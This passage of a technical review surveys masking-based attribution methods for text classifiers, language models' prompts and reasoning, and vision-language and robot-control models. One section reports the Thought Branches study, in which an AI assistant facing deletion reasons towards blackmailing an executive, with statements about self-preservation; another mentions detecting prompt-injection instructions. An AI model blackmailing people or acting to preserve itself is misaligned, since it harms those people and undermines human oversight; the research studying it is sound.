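Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, use a large language model to fill the gaps that LIME leaves when it removes words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes 20 versions of each text, each for a different mask, and must leave the visible words unchanged. It tries to preserve the classifier's prediction in ten versions and to change it in the other ten. The masks favour words that are likely to matter, such as strong sentiment words. The instructions for changing the prediction forbid synonyms, such as replacing "terrible" with "poor". A linear fit then gives each word its score, as in LIME.

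The evaluation tested the method on BERT classifiers with 150 texts, 50 each from SST-2, HateXplain (toxic posts) and CoLA (ungrammatical sentences). It compared the scores with human rationales, the words people marked as reasons for the label. ROC-AUC is the chance that a marked word outranks an unmarked one, so 0.5 is random. PR-AUC depends more on whether the top-ranked words are marked. Integrated gradients adds up the model's gradients between a blank input and the real one. LLiMe has a language model paraphrase the text freely.

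| Method | SST-2 ROC-AUC | SST-2 PR-AUC | HateXplain ROC-AUC | CoLA ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.366 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.455 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.483 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.299 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.425 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM has the highest ROC-AUC on all three datasets, but on SST-2 it leads integrated gradients by only 0.016 and is behind on PR-AUC. Its ROC-AUC on SST-2 fell to 0.578 when GPT-4.1 wrote the infills. Changing only how the fit weights the samples moved that score between 0.655 and 0.697, a wider range than the lead over integrated gradients.

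The comparison with LIME is odd because LIME does much worse than chance on HateXplain and CoLA. Reversing its ranking on CoLA would give about 0.745, better than LIME-LLM. One possible cause is that LIME explained the same class for every text. On SST-2, which had equal numbers of positive and negative texts, the errors would roughly cancel out and give a score near 0.5, but on CoLA, where every test sentence was ungrammatical, they would all go in the same direction. This is a guess, but the reported 135% gain over LIME shouldn't carry much weight until someone rules it out.

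Human rationales show why people think a label is right, not what the classifier used. A faithful map of the newsgroup classifier in the LIME paper would mark "Posting" and score badly against human rationales, while a map that marked the religious words would score well. Testing only correct predictions, as Mihaila and colleagues did, doesn't remove this problem, because the newsgroup classifier was usually right too. According to their appendix, the annotators for SST-2 and CoLA checked rationales written by a language model, but the main text says they labelled the texts independently. If the appendix is accurate, the rationales may partly reflect the language model's judgement.

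The design of the infills could also push the scores towards human expectations. The linear fit uses which words were hidden, but not whether the language model's infill was meant to change the prediction. Suppose "film" is hidden in eight of the ten versions meant to change it and in two of the ten others. If the classifier's output is 0.1 for the first group and 0.9 for the second, the average output is 0.26 with "film" hidden and 0.74 with it visible, even if the classifier ignores the word. Fitting all the words together can correct some of this, but SST-2 sentences have about 20 tokens, so the fit has to estimate about 20 weights from 20 samples. If the versions meant to change the prediction hid sentiment words more often than the others did, this would also inflate the scores of those words, which people tend to mark too.

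McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, found that rewrites by large language models read naturally but often fail to change a BERT classifier's prediction. Such failures are informative for LIME-LLM, because if "dreadful" replaces "wonderful" and the classifier still predicts "positive", its prediction must depend on something else in the sentence.

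## Ablating prompts and resampling reasoning in large language models

A masking method can track the number a classifier returns, but a large language model returns text, which may differ on every run. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) therefore keep the reply the model has already written, remove sentences from the context (the documents supplied with the question), and measure how probable that reply remains.

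### Removing sentences from the context

ContextCite works much like LIME, with the sentences of the context as features:

1. Draw a mask m in which each sentence has a 50% chance of staying, and delete the other sentences.
2. Run the model on what is left and read off f(m), the probability it gives to the original reply. This is the product of the probabilities of the reply's tokens, so the model doesn't have to write anything new.
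3. Convert f(m) to log-odds, g(m), because probabilities can't leave the range from 0 to 1, which makes them awkward for a linear fit.
4. Repeat for n masks, then find the weights w and the constant b that minimise the expression below.

Σ (g(m) − w·m − b)² + λ · Σ|w|

The first sum runs over the masks and the second over the sentences. Each sentence's weight is its score. The penalty λ, a technique called LASSO, sets most weights to exactly zero, and without it the method would need far more masks. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences and the fit used 32 masks, too few for ordinary least squares to determine 98 weights. Two sentences accounted for most of the reply, and the effect of removing both was roughly the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

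To explain one statement within a longer reply, ContextCite uses the probability of that statement given the context, the question and the reply up to that point.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets of questions and news summaries. They removed the highest-ranked sentences and measured the drop in the reply's log-probability. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of new random masks. With only 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat rankings based on attention, gradients, text similarity and removing one sentence at a time, and it improved further with more masks.

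It also ranked planted instructions first in more than 95% of prompt injection attacks, in which an attacker hides commands in a document that the model will read. These attacks are an easy case because a single passage controls the reply and nothing else in the context can produce the same effect.

A high score means that a sentence led the model to make the statement, not that the sentence supports it. A sentence that the model misreads should still score high. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the scores to check the model's answers by showing it only the top-ranked sentences and asking whether its answer followed from them. This distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than showing the model the whole context.

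### Repeated evidence and prior knowledge

ContextCite handles repeated evidence better than removing one sentence at a time, but only slightly better once there are several copies. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.95 if at least one sentence stating it is visible and 0.05 otherwise, a difference of 5.9 in log-odds. If k sentences state the answer, each one's expected score without the LASSO penalty is 5.9/2^(k−1), for the same reason that redundant image regions score low in RISE. The last row of the table shows a model that already gives the answer a probability of 0.90 with no context.

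| Case | Score from hiding one sentence | Expected ContextCite score | Probability with no context |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence states the answer | 5.9 | 5.9 | 0.05 |
| Two sentences state it | 0 | 2.9 | 0.05 |
| Five sentences state it | 0 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| One states it, but the model knew it | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

A random mask hides all five copies with probability 1/32, so a run with 32 masks has a 36% chance of never hiding them all. In that case, the output never changes and every sentence scores zero. The LASSO penalty also shrinks small weights, so it may reduce a score of 0.37 to zero even when masking does change the output.

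Cohen-Wang and colleagues justify the penalty by showing that usually only a few sentences are relevant to a statement. But they count a sentence as relevant only if removing it changes the reply's probability at least twofold, and no sentence in the second and third rows would meet that threshold. Some of the sparsity they found may therefore come from sentences that repeat the same information.

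They regard a blank map as the right result when the model's answer comes from its training. That is reasonable, but a map could also be blank because the answer appears many times in the context. The last column of the table distinguishes these cases, so it is worth running the model once without context before interpreting low scores.

### Predicting the effects from attention

ContextCite needs at least 32 extra runs for every explanation. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, cut this cost with AT2, which predicts the effect of removing a passage from the model's attention weights. A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own weights over the earlier tokens. AT2 scores a passage s as

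Σ θₕ · (attention from the reply to s in head h)

where the sum runs over all heads. The coefficient θₕ expresses how far head h can be trusted. To learn the coefficients, they ran 32 random masks on each of 2,000 training examples and chose the values whose predictions correlated best with the log-odds of the replies.

Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model, as many as ContextCite would need for 2,000 explanations with 32 masks each. After that, a new explanation takes less than half the time of a single run. AT2 did about as well as fitting a separate linear model with many masks, even when its training examples came from a general collection of instructions instead of the task at hand.

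Averaging all heads equally worked much worse on Phi-3.5-mini. For a question about the shortest field goal in a football match, the average gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, while AT2 highlighted tokens related to the answer.

AT2 still only predicts what masking would do. Its coefficients are the same for every prompt, so they reflect typical effects. If a context states a fact five times, the formula can't account for the fact that removing one copy would change nothing. For an important case, it makes sense to remove the passages that AT2 ranks highest and check that the reply's probability falls.

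### What a fixed reply leaves out

Scores that keep the original reply take little compute and avoid the randomness of sampling, but they measure the probability of one exact wording. If removing a sentence makes the model write "the shop opened in 1998" instead of "it opened in 1998", the original wording becomes less probable, which raises the sentence's score even though the answer is the same.

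A more serious problem arises when the reply contains several steps. Suppose a model first writes that Martha Coolidge directed a film and then counts the letters in "Martha". To explain the count, ContextCite removes context sentences but leaves the model's first step in place. Because the name is still in the model's input, the context sentence that supplied it scores close to zero.

In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) present a method called CAGE. They score how much each sentence of the reply depends on the prompt and on the reply's earlier sentences, set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1. They then pass credit back through the earlier sentences to the prompt. For example, if the final answer depends 0.8 on an earlier sentence and 0.2 on prompt sentence B, and that earlier sentence depends only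 on prompt sentence A, then A gets 0.8 and B gets 0.2, whereas counting only direct influence would give A nothing.

Passing credit back improved the deletion scores of five attribution methods in all 80 comparisons across four models and three datasets. On maths problems padded with irrelevant sentences, it spread credit more evenly over the relevant sentences in 17 of 20 comparisons.

However, the rescaling removes information about the absolute size of the effects. Raw effects of 3 and 1 become 0.75 and 0.25, and so do effects of 0.03 and 0.01. When the model could already answer without the context, CAGE's attributions still sum to one, whereas ContextCite's would be close to zero.

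### Fills for generative models

ContextCite deletes text, but many alternatives keep the remaining tokens in their original positions. The MASK symbol is a natural choice for BERT but less useful for generative models, most of which were not trained with it.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces every context token to be explained with the end-of-sequence token, and uses no random masks. It scores the original reply, including its reasoning, with the full context and with the replaced one, then divides the difference in log-probability among the replaced tokens. To do this, it works backwards through the network like a gradient calculation, but uses the actual change between the two runs. For example, if a unit squares its input and the input goes from 1 to 3, the output rises by 8. The gradient at 3 is 6, which would predict a rise of 12, while DeltaTrace uses a slope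 of 8/2 = 4, which is exact. When two inputs to a product change together, each gets half of their joint effect.

The scores add up to the measured difference. A negative score marks a token that made the reply less likely. The scores may also include missingness bias, since a prompt with hundreds of end-of-sequence tokens in the middle is probably unlike anything in the training data.

DeltaTrace had the best deletion score on 10 of 13 tasks with Qwen3-8B, in a test that also used end-of-sequence tokens as the fill. A better test, which needs no fill, measured how much of the known evidence each method ranked near the top. On tasks that require following a chain of variable assignments, DeltaTrace ranked 88% of the evidence near the top, compared with 79% for the next best method. On HotpotQA, it came second by one example out of 48.

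Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, test attribution maps by stopping the model from attending to the hidden tokens, as AT2 does. They prefer this to deletion because it leaves token positions unchanged. AtMan, one of the methods they tested, also works by altering attention, and needs about one run per input token. It scored 0.055, barely above the −0.006 of a random ranking, while their own attention-based method scored 0.315. Evidently, a method can hide tokens the same way the test does and still score poorly. AtMan may have suffered from redundancy, since neighbouring tokens often carry the same information.

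Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, swap a token for those with the most similar embeddings. They sample several replies to each version of the prompt and compare their meanings, counting a difference only if it exceeds the usual variation between replies to the same prompt. The score therefore doesn't depend on the exact wording of one fixed reply, and the method works on models that return only text. But it measures sensitivity to a small change in a word, not to the word's removal. If the neighbour of "large" is "big", "large" will score low even if the reply depends on size.

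**The model's own guesses.** Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over every token in the vocabulary, weighted by how likely the model itself considers it at that position, given the prompt on both sides. The score of a token is

log [P(reply | prompt) / P(reply | prompt with that token unknown)]

This is a conditional fill, like the averaging over BERT's predictions in text classifiers, and it has the same weakness with predictable words. If the model assigns the original token probability q, the score can't exceed log(1/q), which is only 0.11 when q is 0.9.

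The best available comparison of two fills comes from papers designed to test something else. Walker and Ewetz tested one method that fills with end-of-sequence tokens and another, ReAGent, that fills with another language model's predictions. When credit was passed back through the reply, each method had the better deletion score in four of eight comparisons, and their scores never differed by more than 0.012. ReAGent did slightly better on the maths test, which needs no fill. Liang and colleagues compared the same two methods on evidence recovery, where the end-of-sequence method did better on nine of eleven tasks and tied on one. The largest gap was 39% against 24%.

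Neither fill is clearly better on this evidence, and the two methods may differ in other ways. Two fills could also get the same average score while ranking the sentences quite differently. Measuring that difference would require keeping the masks and scoring fixed, changing only the fill, and counting how many top-ranked sentences stay the same, as Jain and colleagues did with coloured patches.

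### High scores on filler tokens

Maps of prompts can give high scores to tokens with no apparent content, such as line breaks or punctuation. These scores can be correct when the reply is fixed. If removing the dashes from a list in the prompt lowers the probability of the reply's opening dash from 0.9 to 0.3, the reply's log-probability falls by 1.1. It falls by the same amount if removing a fact lowers the probability of the answer's key word from 0.9 to 0.3. The dashes did influence the reply, but most users wanted to know what influenced the answer. Scoring only the tokens that state the answer would remove much of the effect of formatting on the scores.

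The choice of fill also affects the scores. Deleting a line break may join two words and change how the model splits them into tokens. A fill based on the model's own predictions limits the score of any punctuation mark the model could have predicted.

Some high scores are just noise, but heat maps colour the highest-ranked words darkest even if none of them had a measurable effect. Rauba and colleagues show a clinical prompt in which none of the five top-ranked words changed the replies significantly. They also compared word rankings for the same prompt across seven models and found correlations from −0.07 to 0.44. They interpret this as a difference between models, but it could also be sampling noise. Comparing two independent runs of the same model would help to separate the two.

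### Resampling a sentence of reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. One way to test how much a sentence in that reasoning mattered is to delete it, but this leaves the later sentences in place, including any that depend on it. An older approach stops the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Thought Anchors* that this underestimates the importance of plans, because a good plan doesn't help a model that has to answer before carrying it out.

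They resample instead. To score sentence i, they keep everything before it and let the model write a new sentence i and everything that follows, 100 times. They compare the final answers with those from 100 continuations that keep the original sentence. They use only continuations whose new sentence differs in meaning from the original, judged by the similarity of the sentences' embeddings, because near-paraphrases aren't informative. The score is the KL divergence between the distributions of final answers with a different sentence and with the original one. Sridhar and colleagues also used KL divergence to measure missingness bias.

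One of their problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the five base-16 digits take four binary digits each and the first of those 20 is a leading zero. The model's reasoning was leading to 20 until sentence 13, where it switched to converting the number to decimal first. The following counts are invented to show how a sentence like this is scored.

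| Continuations | Answer 19 | Answer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence kept (100) | 80 | 20 |
| New sentence with a similar meaning (60) | 48 | 12 |
| New sentence with a different meaning (40) | 10 | 30 |

With a different sentence, the shares are 0.25 and 0.75, and the score is 0.25 · ln(0.25/0.80) + 0.75 · ln(0.75/0.20) = 0.70. Using all 100 new continuations would lower the score to 0.13, because most of them restated the original idea.

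The score has no sign, so a sentence that steers the model toward a wrong answer can score as high as one that corrects it. If all 100 continuations with the original sentence had ended in 19, the formula would divide by zero, and the result would depend on how the software handles division by zero. With samples of 40 and 100 and two possible answers, a sentence with no effect would still score about 0.02 on average by chance.

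Bogdan and colleagues applied resampling to 20 solutions of hard maths problems by a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. Sentences that made plans or expressed doubt scored higher than calculations, whereas calculations scored highest when the model was forced to answer. In the example with binary digits, resampling showed a jump in accuracy at sentence 13 that did not appear with forced answers. A typical solution had 144 sentences, so explaining one takes about 14,400 continuations.

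They also measured links between sentences by blocking attention to one sentence and recording the effect on each later one. These links agreed only weakly with those from resampling: the average rank correlation was 0.20, or 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention measures direct effects, while resampling includes effects that pass through other sentences. Even so, two reasonable ways of removing the same sentence gave quite different rankings of its effects on later sentences.

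### Hand-written and resampled sentences

Researchers often test a model's reasoning by inserting their own sentences into it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared such edits with sentences the model might have written itself. In their main scenario, an AI assistant at a fictional company learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. The researchers collected reasoning that ended in blackmail and inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other options.

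The inserted sentences were written by hand, by another model, or by the same model in a different context. For comparison, other sentences came from sampling the model's next sentence many times at that same point and picking those with the intended meaning. The table shows how often each type changed the text immediately after it, in this scenario and in a similar one about whistleblowing.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
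|---|---|---|---|---|
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Hand-written | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

The immediate differences were modest, especially for changes of plan in the blackmail scenario, but the effects on the final decision differed much more. Borrowed and hand-written sentences mostly had effects near zero, while resampled ones reduced blackmail substantially and in some cases eliminated it.

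The model's next words depend only on the text so far, not on who wrote it, so the gap between the effects of hand-written and model-generated sentences must come from their wording. Macar and colleagues report that hand-written sentences often fitted badly and that the model ignored them or soon overrode them. They conclude that such edits understate the influence of reasoning. That is right for measuring how the model's own doubts affect its decisions. For someone who wants to steer a model by inserting a warning, the small effect of hand-written text is the relevant result.

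### Ideas that return after removal

A model may drop an idea and return to it three sentences later. Thought Anchors would then give the idea a low score even if it is essential. Macar and colleagues therefore resample again whenever a similar sentence reappears, and count how many attempts it takes to keep the idea out. They compute the KL divergence using only continuations in which the idea never returns.

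Statements about self-preservation, such as a claim that the assistant's survival outweighs other ethical considerations, disappeared after one to four attempts. Removing them barely affected the decision (scores of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail had more influence. Macar and colleagues conclude that the talk of survival justified the decision more than it caused it, though they note that a motive could operate inside the network without appearing in the text.

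The result for self-preservation is more convincing than the one for plans. A high score for plans partly follows from how the score is defined, because a continuation that never again mentions anything like threatening the executive will rarely end in blackmail. The definition does not tie statements about survival to the decision in this way.

### Hints that survive in the reasoning

Removing part of a prompt may not remove its influence if the model's earlier reasoning, which already reflects it, is kept. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where the hinted answer was wrong. They took 40 cases in which the model chose that answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint, pasted in the first few sentences of the reasoning the model had written with the hint, and let it continue 100 times.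 The model chose the hinted answer more often as they pasted in more sentences, and the increase was usually gradual.

This problem affects any method that removes parts of a prompt, holds the reasoning fixed, and scores only the final answer. The hint could score near zero because its influence is already in the reasoning. Scoring the reasoning together with the answer, as DeltaTrace does, would at least credit the hint for making that reasoning more likely.

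The gradual rise is weaker evidence about hints in particular, because adding more of any reasoning that ends in B is likely to make B more probable, with or without a hint. A fairer comparison would paste in reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint.

Macar and colleagues also replaced names on otherwise identical CVs, a direct form of counterfactual replacement. To save computation, they resampled only once from each sentence, but used 500 pieces of reasoning per CV and name. They then averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. Some remarks, such as that a candidate was overqualified, pushed the model towards rejection. Sentences that appeared more often for one group of names than another tended to shift the decision towards the known bias, though the correlation was only 0.25.

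A separate regression attributed 77.5% of the difference between names to which groups of sentences appeared. That figure may be too high because the regression didn't use resampling. A sentence like "Therefore, the answer is no" predicts the decision almost perfectly, so a regression could attribute much of the difference to it. But resampling shows that the sentence has almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning has already determined the decision.

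## Masking the images given to vision-language and robot-control models

Vision-language models answer questions about images, and vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Masking the images can show which parts either kind of model uses. A movement is a list of numbers, so RISE's masking method can explain it with little change. An answer in words is harder to explain, partly because the model may not have needed the image.

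### Random masks on a robot's cameras

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, applied RISE-style masks to π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm using front, overhead and wrist cameras. They used N = 100 masks, a 7×7 grid, a keep probability of p = 0.3 and a blurred copy of the image as the fill. The score of a region is

S = (1/(N(1 − p))) · Σ ‖aₖ − a*‖² · (1 − mₖ)

where a* is the action that π0.5 predicts from the full images, aₖ is its action under mask k, and mₖ is that mask's value at the region. The score estimates the average squared change in the action when the region is hidden. RISE averages over the masks that keep a region, while this score averages over the masks that hide it, because a large value here means that masking made a difference.

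As in RISE, irrelevant regions receive the average score over all masks, not zero. For example, if the action changes by 1.3 on average when the gripper is hidden and by 0.3 when it is visible, the gripper scores 1.3 and an irrelevant patch of wall scores 1.0.

Zhang and colleagues chose 100 masks and p = 0.3 because the action changed least with these settings. This criterion is odd, because masks that barely affect the robot's action reveal little about which parts of the image it uses. They also give 0.25 as the standard deviation of the perturbation used to produce the fill. If this means a blur of 0.25 pixels, the "hidden" regions would look almost unchanged.

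### What 100 masks can resolve

For a model that always outputs c, the noise in a RISE score is c·√((1 − p)/(pN)). Here the masks that hide a region supply its score, so p and 1 − p trade places:

c·√(p/((1 − p)N))

At p = 0.3, this noise is 0.065c with 100 masks and 0.007c with 8,000, before smoothing reduces both by about a third. The noise in the difference between two regions is √2 times larger, or 0.09c and 0.01c. If a gap must be twice the noise to be convincing, 100 masks can separate regions whose scores differ by about 19% of the average, and 8,000 can separate regions that differ by 2%. In the example above, 100 masks would probably be enough to detect the gripper, but could easily miss an object with a third of its effect.

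The formula does not apply when the output varies from mask to mask, as the change in a robot's action does. This change also has no fixed upper limit, so one mask that sends the arm towards the wrong object can outweigh dozens of others. Comparisons between regions then need the root mean square of the changes in place of c. If one mask in ten causes a change of 10 and the rest cause none, the average change is 1 but the root mean square is 3.2. The noise in the difference between two regions rises from 0.09 to 0.29, about as large as the gripper's lead over the wall.

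π0.5 also generates its actions from random noise. Unless that noise is held fixed, the action can change between runs on the same images, which would add to every region's score.

Averaging over an episode may not help much, because the algorithm draws its masks once and reuses them at every time step, so their accidental patterns repeat. Using 8,000 masks would take about seven minutes per time step, compared with five seconds for 100.

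### Irrelevant regions and failed tasks

Zhang and colleagues used a simulator that labels every pixel as part of the robot, something relevant to the task, or irrelevant background. They measured the share of irrelevant pixels among the 10% with the highest scores. Across 41 tasks, this share correlated at −0.77 with the robot's success rate, so the robot failed more often on tasks where its actions seemed to depend on the background.

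They tried five cut-offs, and 10% gave the strongest correlation. The plot has 205 points, but they come from only 41 tasks, each run with five random seeds, and success rates changed little between seeds. A correlation this strong across 41 tasks is still unlikely to be due to chance.

Its cause is less clear. Each mask cell is a seventh of the image wide, so a small object's high score spreads onto the background around it. Tasks with small objects may also be harder. If so, they would have both low success and a high share of irrelevant pixels, even if the robot relied only on the object. Comparing tasks with objects of similar size would help rule this out.

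A change in the action also doesn't necessarily affect the outcome, since a robot can take a different path to the same cup. *Assessing the Marginal Utility of Exocentric Head Views* (2026), which uses random masks to compare a robot's cameras, warns against treating such maps as evidence about task success. *VLA-Trace* (2026) measures success directly by masking objects, the gripper, the robot's body or the background with black or a coarse mosaic, then letting the robot attempt the task. Its main results average over the fills, which makes any missingness bias hard to see.

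### Two tests of the robot maps

In their first test, Zhang and colleagues added noise to the irrelevant regions and checked whether the maps stayed the same. The average cosine similarity was 0.995, compared with 0.959 for maps of the model's attention. But cosine similarity is a poor measure for maps with a large constant part. For example, if two maps each score 1.3 on a different tenth of the image and 1.0 everywhere else, their similarity is 0.992 even though their high-scoring regions don't overlap at all.

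The second test altered the texture or shape of irrelevant regions, or covered them with patches, in 1,000 episodes. For the new method, the change in the map correlated with the change in the action at 0.64 to 0.78, depending on the alteration, compared with 0.49 to 0.64 for attention. This test favours the new method because its maps, unlike attention maps, are computed from actions. A more informative test would hide a high-scoring region and a low-scoring region of the same size, and check which one changes the action more.

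### When the question gives the answer away

If masking part of the image barely changes a vision-language model's answer, the evidence may appear in several places, or the model may have answered from the question alone. The second case is common on standard benchmarks. *MMGist* (2026) reports that models given only the text correctly answered 66.7% of the diagram questions in AI2D and 51.2% of the college-level questions in MMMU. Some questions were worded so that only one option made sense, and others needed only general knowledge.

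In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models answered correctly without the image on 2,190 of 4,751 questions. This criterion is easy to meet by chance, since five independent random guesses at a four-option question would include a correct one 76% of the time. The gain in accuracy from seeing the image is a more informative measure, and it ranged from 1 percentage point on a set of medical questions to 77 on questions about scanned documents.

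Models can also answer correctly without either the image or relevant knowledge. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found that models sometimes gave the same answer to every question and scored well because that answer was often correct. On other tasks in the same study, removing the images lowered scores by up to 60 points. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) rewrote questions so that they couldn't be answered from the text, and the accuracy of open models collapsed without the image.

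As with text prompts, running the model once without the image helps to interpret a flat attribution map, but there is more than one way to remove the image.

### Black, half-black and absent images

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, tested seven open models with part of the image blacked out and with no image. The table gives the range of accuracy across the models. POPE's questions are about whether a named object is in the photo, and the other two benchmarks contain more varied questions.

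| Benchmark | Full image | Half black | Three-quarters black | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 94–98% | 85–89% | 76–81% | 50–57% |
| A-OKVQA | 77–90% | 69–79% | 64–72% | 38–51% |
| MME | 79–92% | 71–86% | 66–81% | 50–56% |

Lan and colleagues conclude that benchmark accuracy is surprisingly insensitive to the loss of visual detail. Their conclusion is fair, but the models clearly used the image, and the quarter of it left visible may often have shown the object or a scene where the object was likely to appear.

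The 50% score on POPE without an image also doesn't come from random guessing. In a version of the test that allowed "unknown" as an answer, six of the seven models said "no" to almost every question they answered, and "no" is the correct answer to half the questions.

A wholly black image, which Lan and colleagues did not report on, would differ from no image. The vision encoder, the part of the model that processes images, turns a black picture into tokens just as it does a photo (576 tokens in LLaVA-1.5, for example). The tokens encode that there is an image and that it is dark, and they take a share of the language model's attention. "No" is then a sensible answer to "Is there a dog in the image?", whereas with no image the question has no correct answer.

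Leaving the image out can also lower a model's score for reasons other than the missing visual evidence. On exam questions that need no image, *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) measured an accuracy of 39.8% for LLaVA and 53.9% for Vicuna, the language model LLaVA was built from. LLaVA had evidently become worse at handling plain text. The wording of the prompt also affects the score. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 scored lower when told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when asked the same question as if the image were there.

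The fill can also affect how often a model answers "unknown" when the image is degraded. Qwen3-VL-32B gave that answer to 5% of the POPE questions when three quarters of the image was black, and to 81% when Lan and colleagues instead blended the image with 75% noise.

The effect of masking also depends on where in the model it happens. Removing 75% of the image tokens after the vision encoder lowered the POPE accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL-4B by about 3%, while blacking out 75% of the image lowered it by 18 points. The encoder has already mixed information between patches, so the remaining tokens can still contain information about the removed ones.

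### Hiding the object in the question

Lan and colleagues also hid only the object that the question was about. Before masking, Qwen3-VL-8B answered that the object was present for 99% of the photos that contained it. This rate fell to 94% when they blacked out the object along its exact outline, to 84% when they blacked out a box around it, and to 34% when they used an image generator to replace it with an unrelated object.

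They treat a lower rate as better in every case, but the right answer depends on the fill. A black shape with the outline of a baseball glove still suggests a glove, and a black box at the end of a player's arm may well be hiding one. After the replacement, the photo shows something else there, so "yes" is a mistake. The 34% rate after replacement is therefore better evidence of a fault than the 84% rate with the black fill.

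Checking only whether the answer changes also misses much of the effect. Blacking out the outline lowered the average log-odds of "yes" against "no" from 4.56 to 2.20, but the answer usually stayed the same. A masking method for these models should therefore score the probability of an answer, as RISE does for a class.

### Separating failures of seeing from failures of reasoning

In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used masking to find out why models get questions such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" wrong. They first showed that the models store an object's position in their internal representation of the object's name. In LLaVA-1.5 7B and LLaMA-3.2 Vision 11B, wrong answers tended to come with wrong stored positions, so the error probably occurred before the model began to reason about left and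 right.

To locate it more precisely, they blurred either the object's box or one of four regions elsewhere in the photo. They measured

(lowest P(correct) with another region blurred) − (P(correct) with the object blurred)

A negative value means blurring some other region lowered the probability of the correct answer more than blurring the object did. LLaVA's values were significantly lower for wrong answers than for right ones, which the researchers interpret as a failure of its vision encoder to find the object. They found no such difference for LLaMA, so they attribute its failures to a later stage, where information passes from the image to the words.

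However, a model that finds the object perfectly could also produce LLaVA's result. Suppose a model locates the dog but reverses left and right, and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2. Blurring the dog removes the basis for the error and might raise that probability to 0.5, while blurring the background leaves it at 0.2. The measure is then −0.3. Using the probability of the model's original answer would avoid this problem.

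Another experiment supports the diagnosis for LLaVA. Inserting the correct position into an early layer raised its accuracy by 13.4% on artificial images, as expected if the encoder had supplied the wrong position. LLaMA's largest gain was about 1%, which only weakly supports the claim about where it fails. Kang and colleagues call their conclusions preliminary.

### Blurred patches and padded words

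When a vision-language model reasons in writing about an image, an explanation has to trace evidence through that text and compare image patches with words. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, do this with a method called VTRACE:

1. Estimate from the model's attention layers how much each token contributes directly to each later token, and store the results in a matrix W.
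2. Add up the contributions along all paths through the reasoning, W + W² + W³ and so on, after scaling W so that its largest entry is 1.
3. Rescale the image scores so that image and question get the right shares of the total.

Like CAGE, step 2 also counts evidence that reaches the answer through the reasoning. In one example, a police officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct contribution, but 2nd when all paths were counted.

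For step 3, VTRACE replaces the image tokens, the question tokens or both with padding, a symbol that normally fills unused space. It records the drops in the response's log-probability, D_image, D_question and D_both. The image's contribution is its Shapley value in a game with two players:

½ · (D_image + D_both − D_question)

The evaluation still replaces question tokens with padding, but it blurs image regions and reruns the vision encoder. Blurring preserves a patch's colours and rough shapes, whereas padding removes a word entirely. Hiding a word and a patch that matter equally can therefore cause different drops, and a ranking that puts the word first will score better on the test.

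The mismatch also affects step 3. Suppose padding the image lowers the log-probability by 4, padding the question lowers it by 4, and padding both lowers it by 8. The image's share is then half. If blurring the image instead lowers it by only 2, and blurring the image while padding the question lowers it by 6, the image's share is a third. The model and its response are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the fill.

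This makes it hard to judge Yuan and colleagues' claim that earlier methods underrate visual evidence relative to text. Their rankings of image patches alone are easier to interpret, because every patch gets the same fill. On Qwen3-VL-8B, VTRACE improved the average insertion score for patches by 6.8% and the deletion score by 9.3% over the best earlier methods. Step 3 can't have contributed to these gains, because it doesn't change the order of the patches. In the joint ranking of patches and words, step 3 improved the insertion score only from 0.602 to 0.610 and the deletion score from 0.200 to 0.187. Repeating the joint test with padding for both patches and words would show how much of the gain from step 3 depends on the choice of fill.

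## Grading attribution maps by deleting what they mark as important

Many of the comparisons so far relied on deletion and insertion scores. Both scores require masking the input, so they need a fill, just as the maps do. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out that a faithfulness score of this kind can itself be regarded as an explanation method. A good score then means that two masking methods agree, possibly because they share a fault.

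### Grey for deletion, blur for insertion

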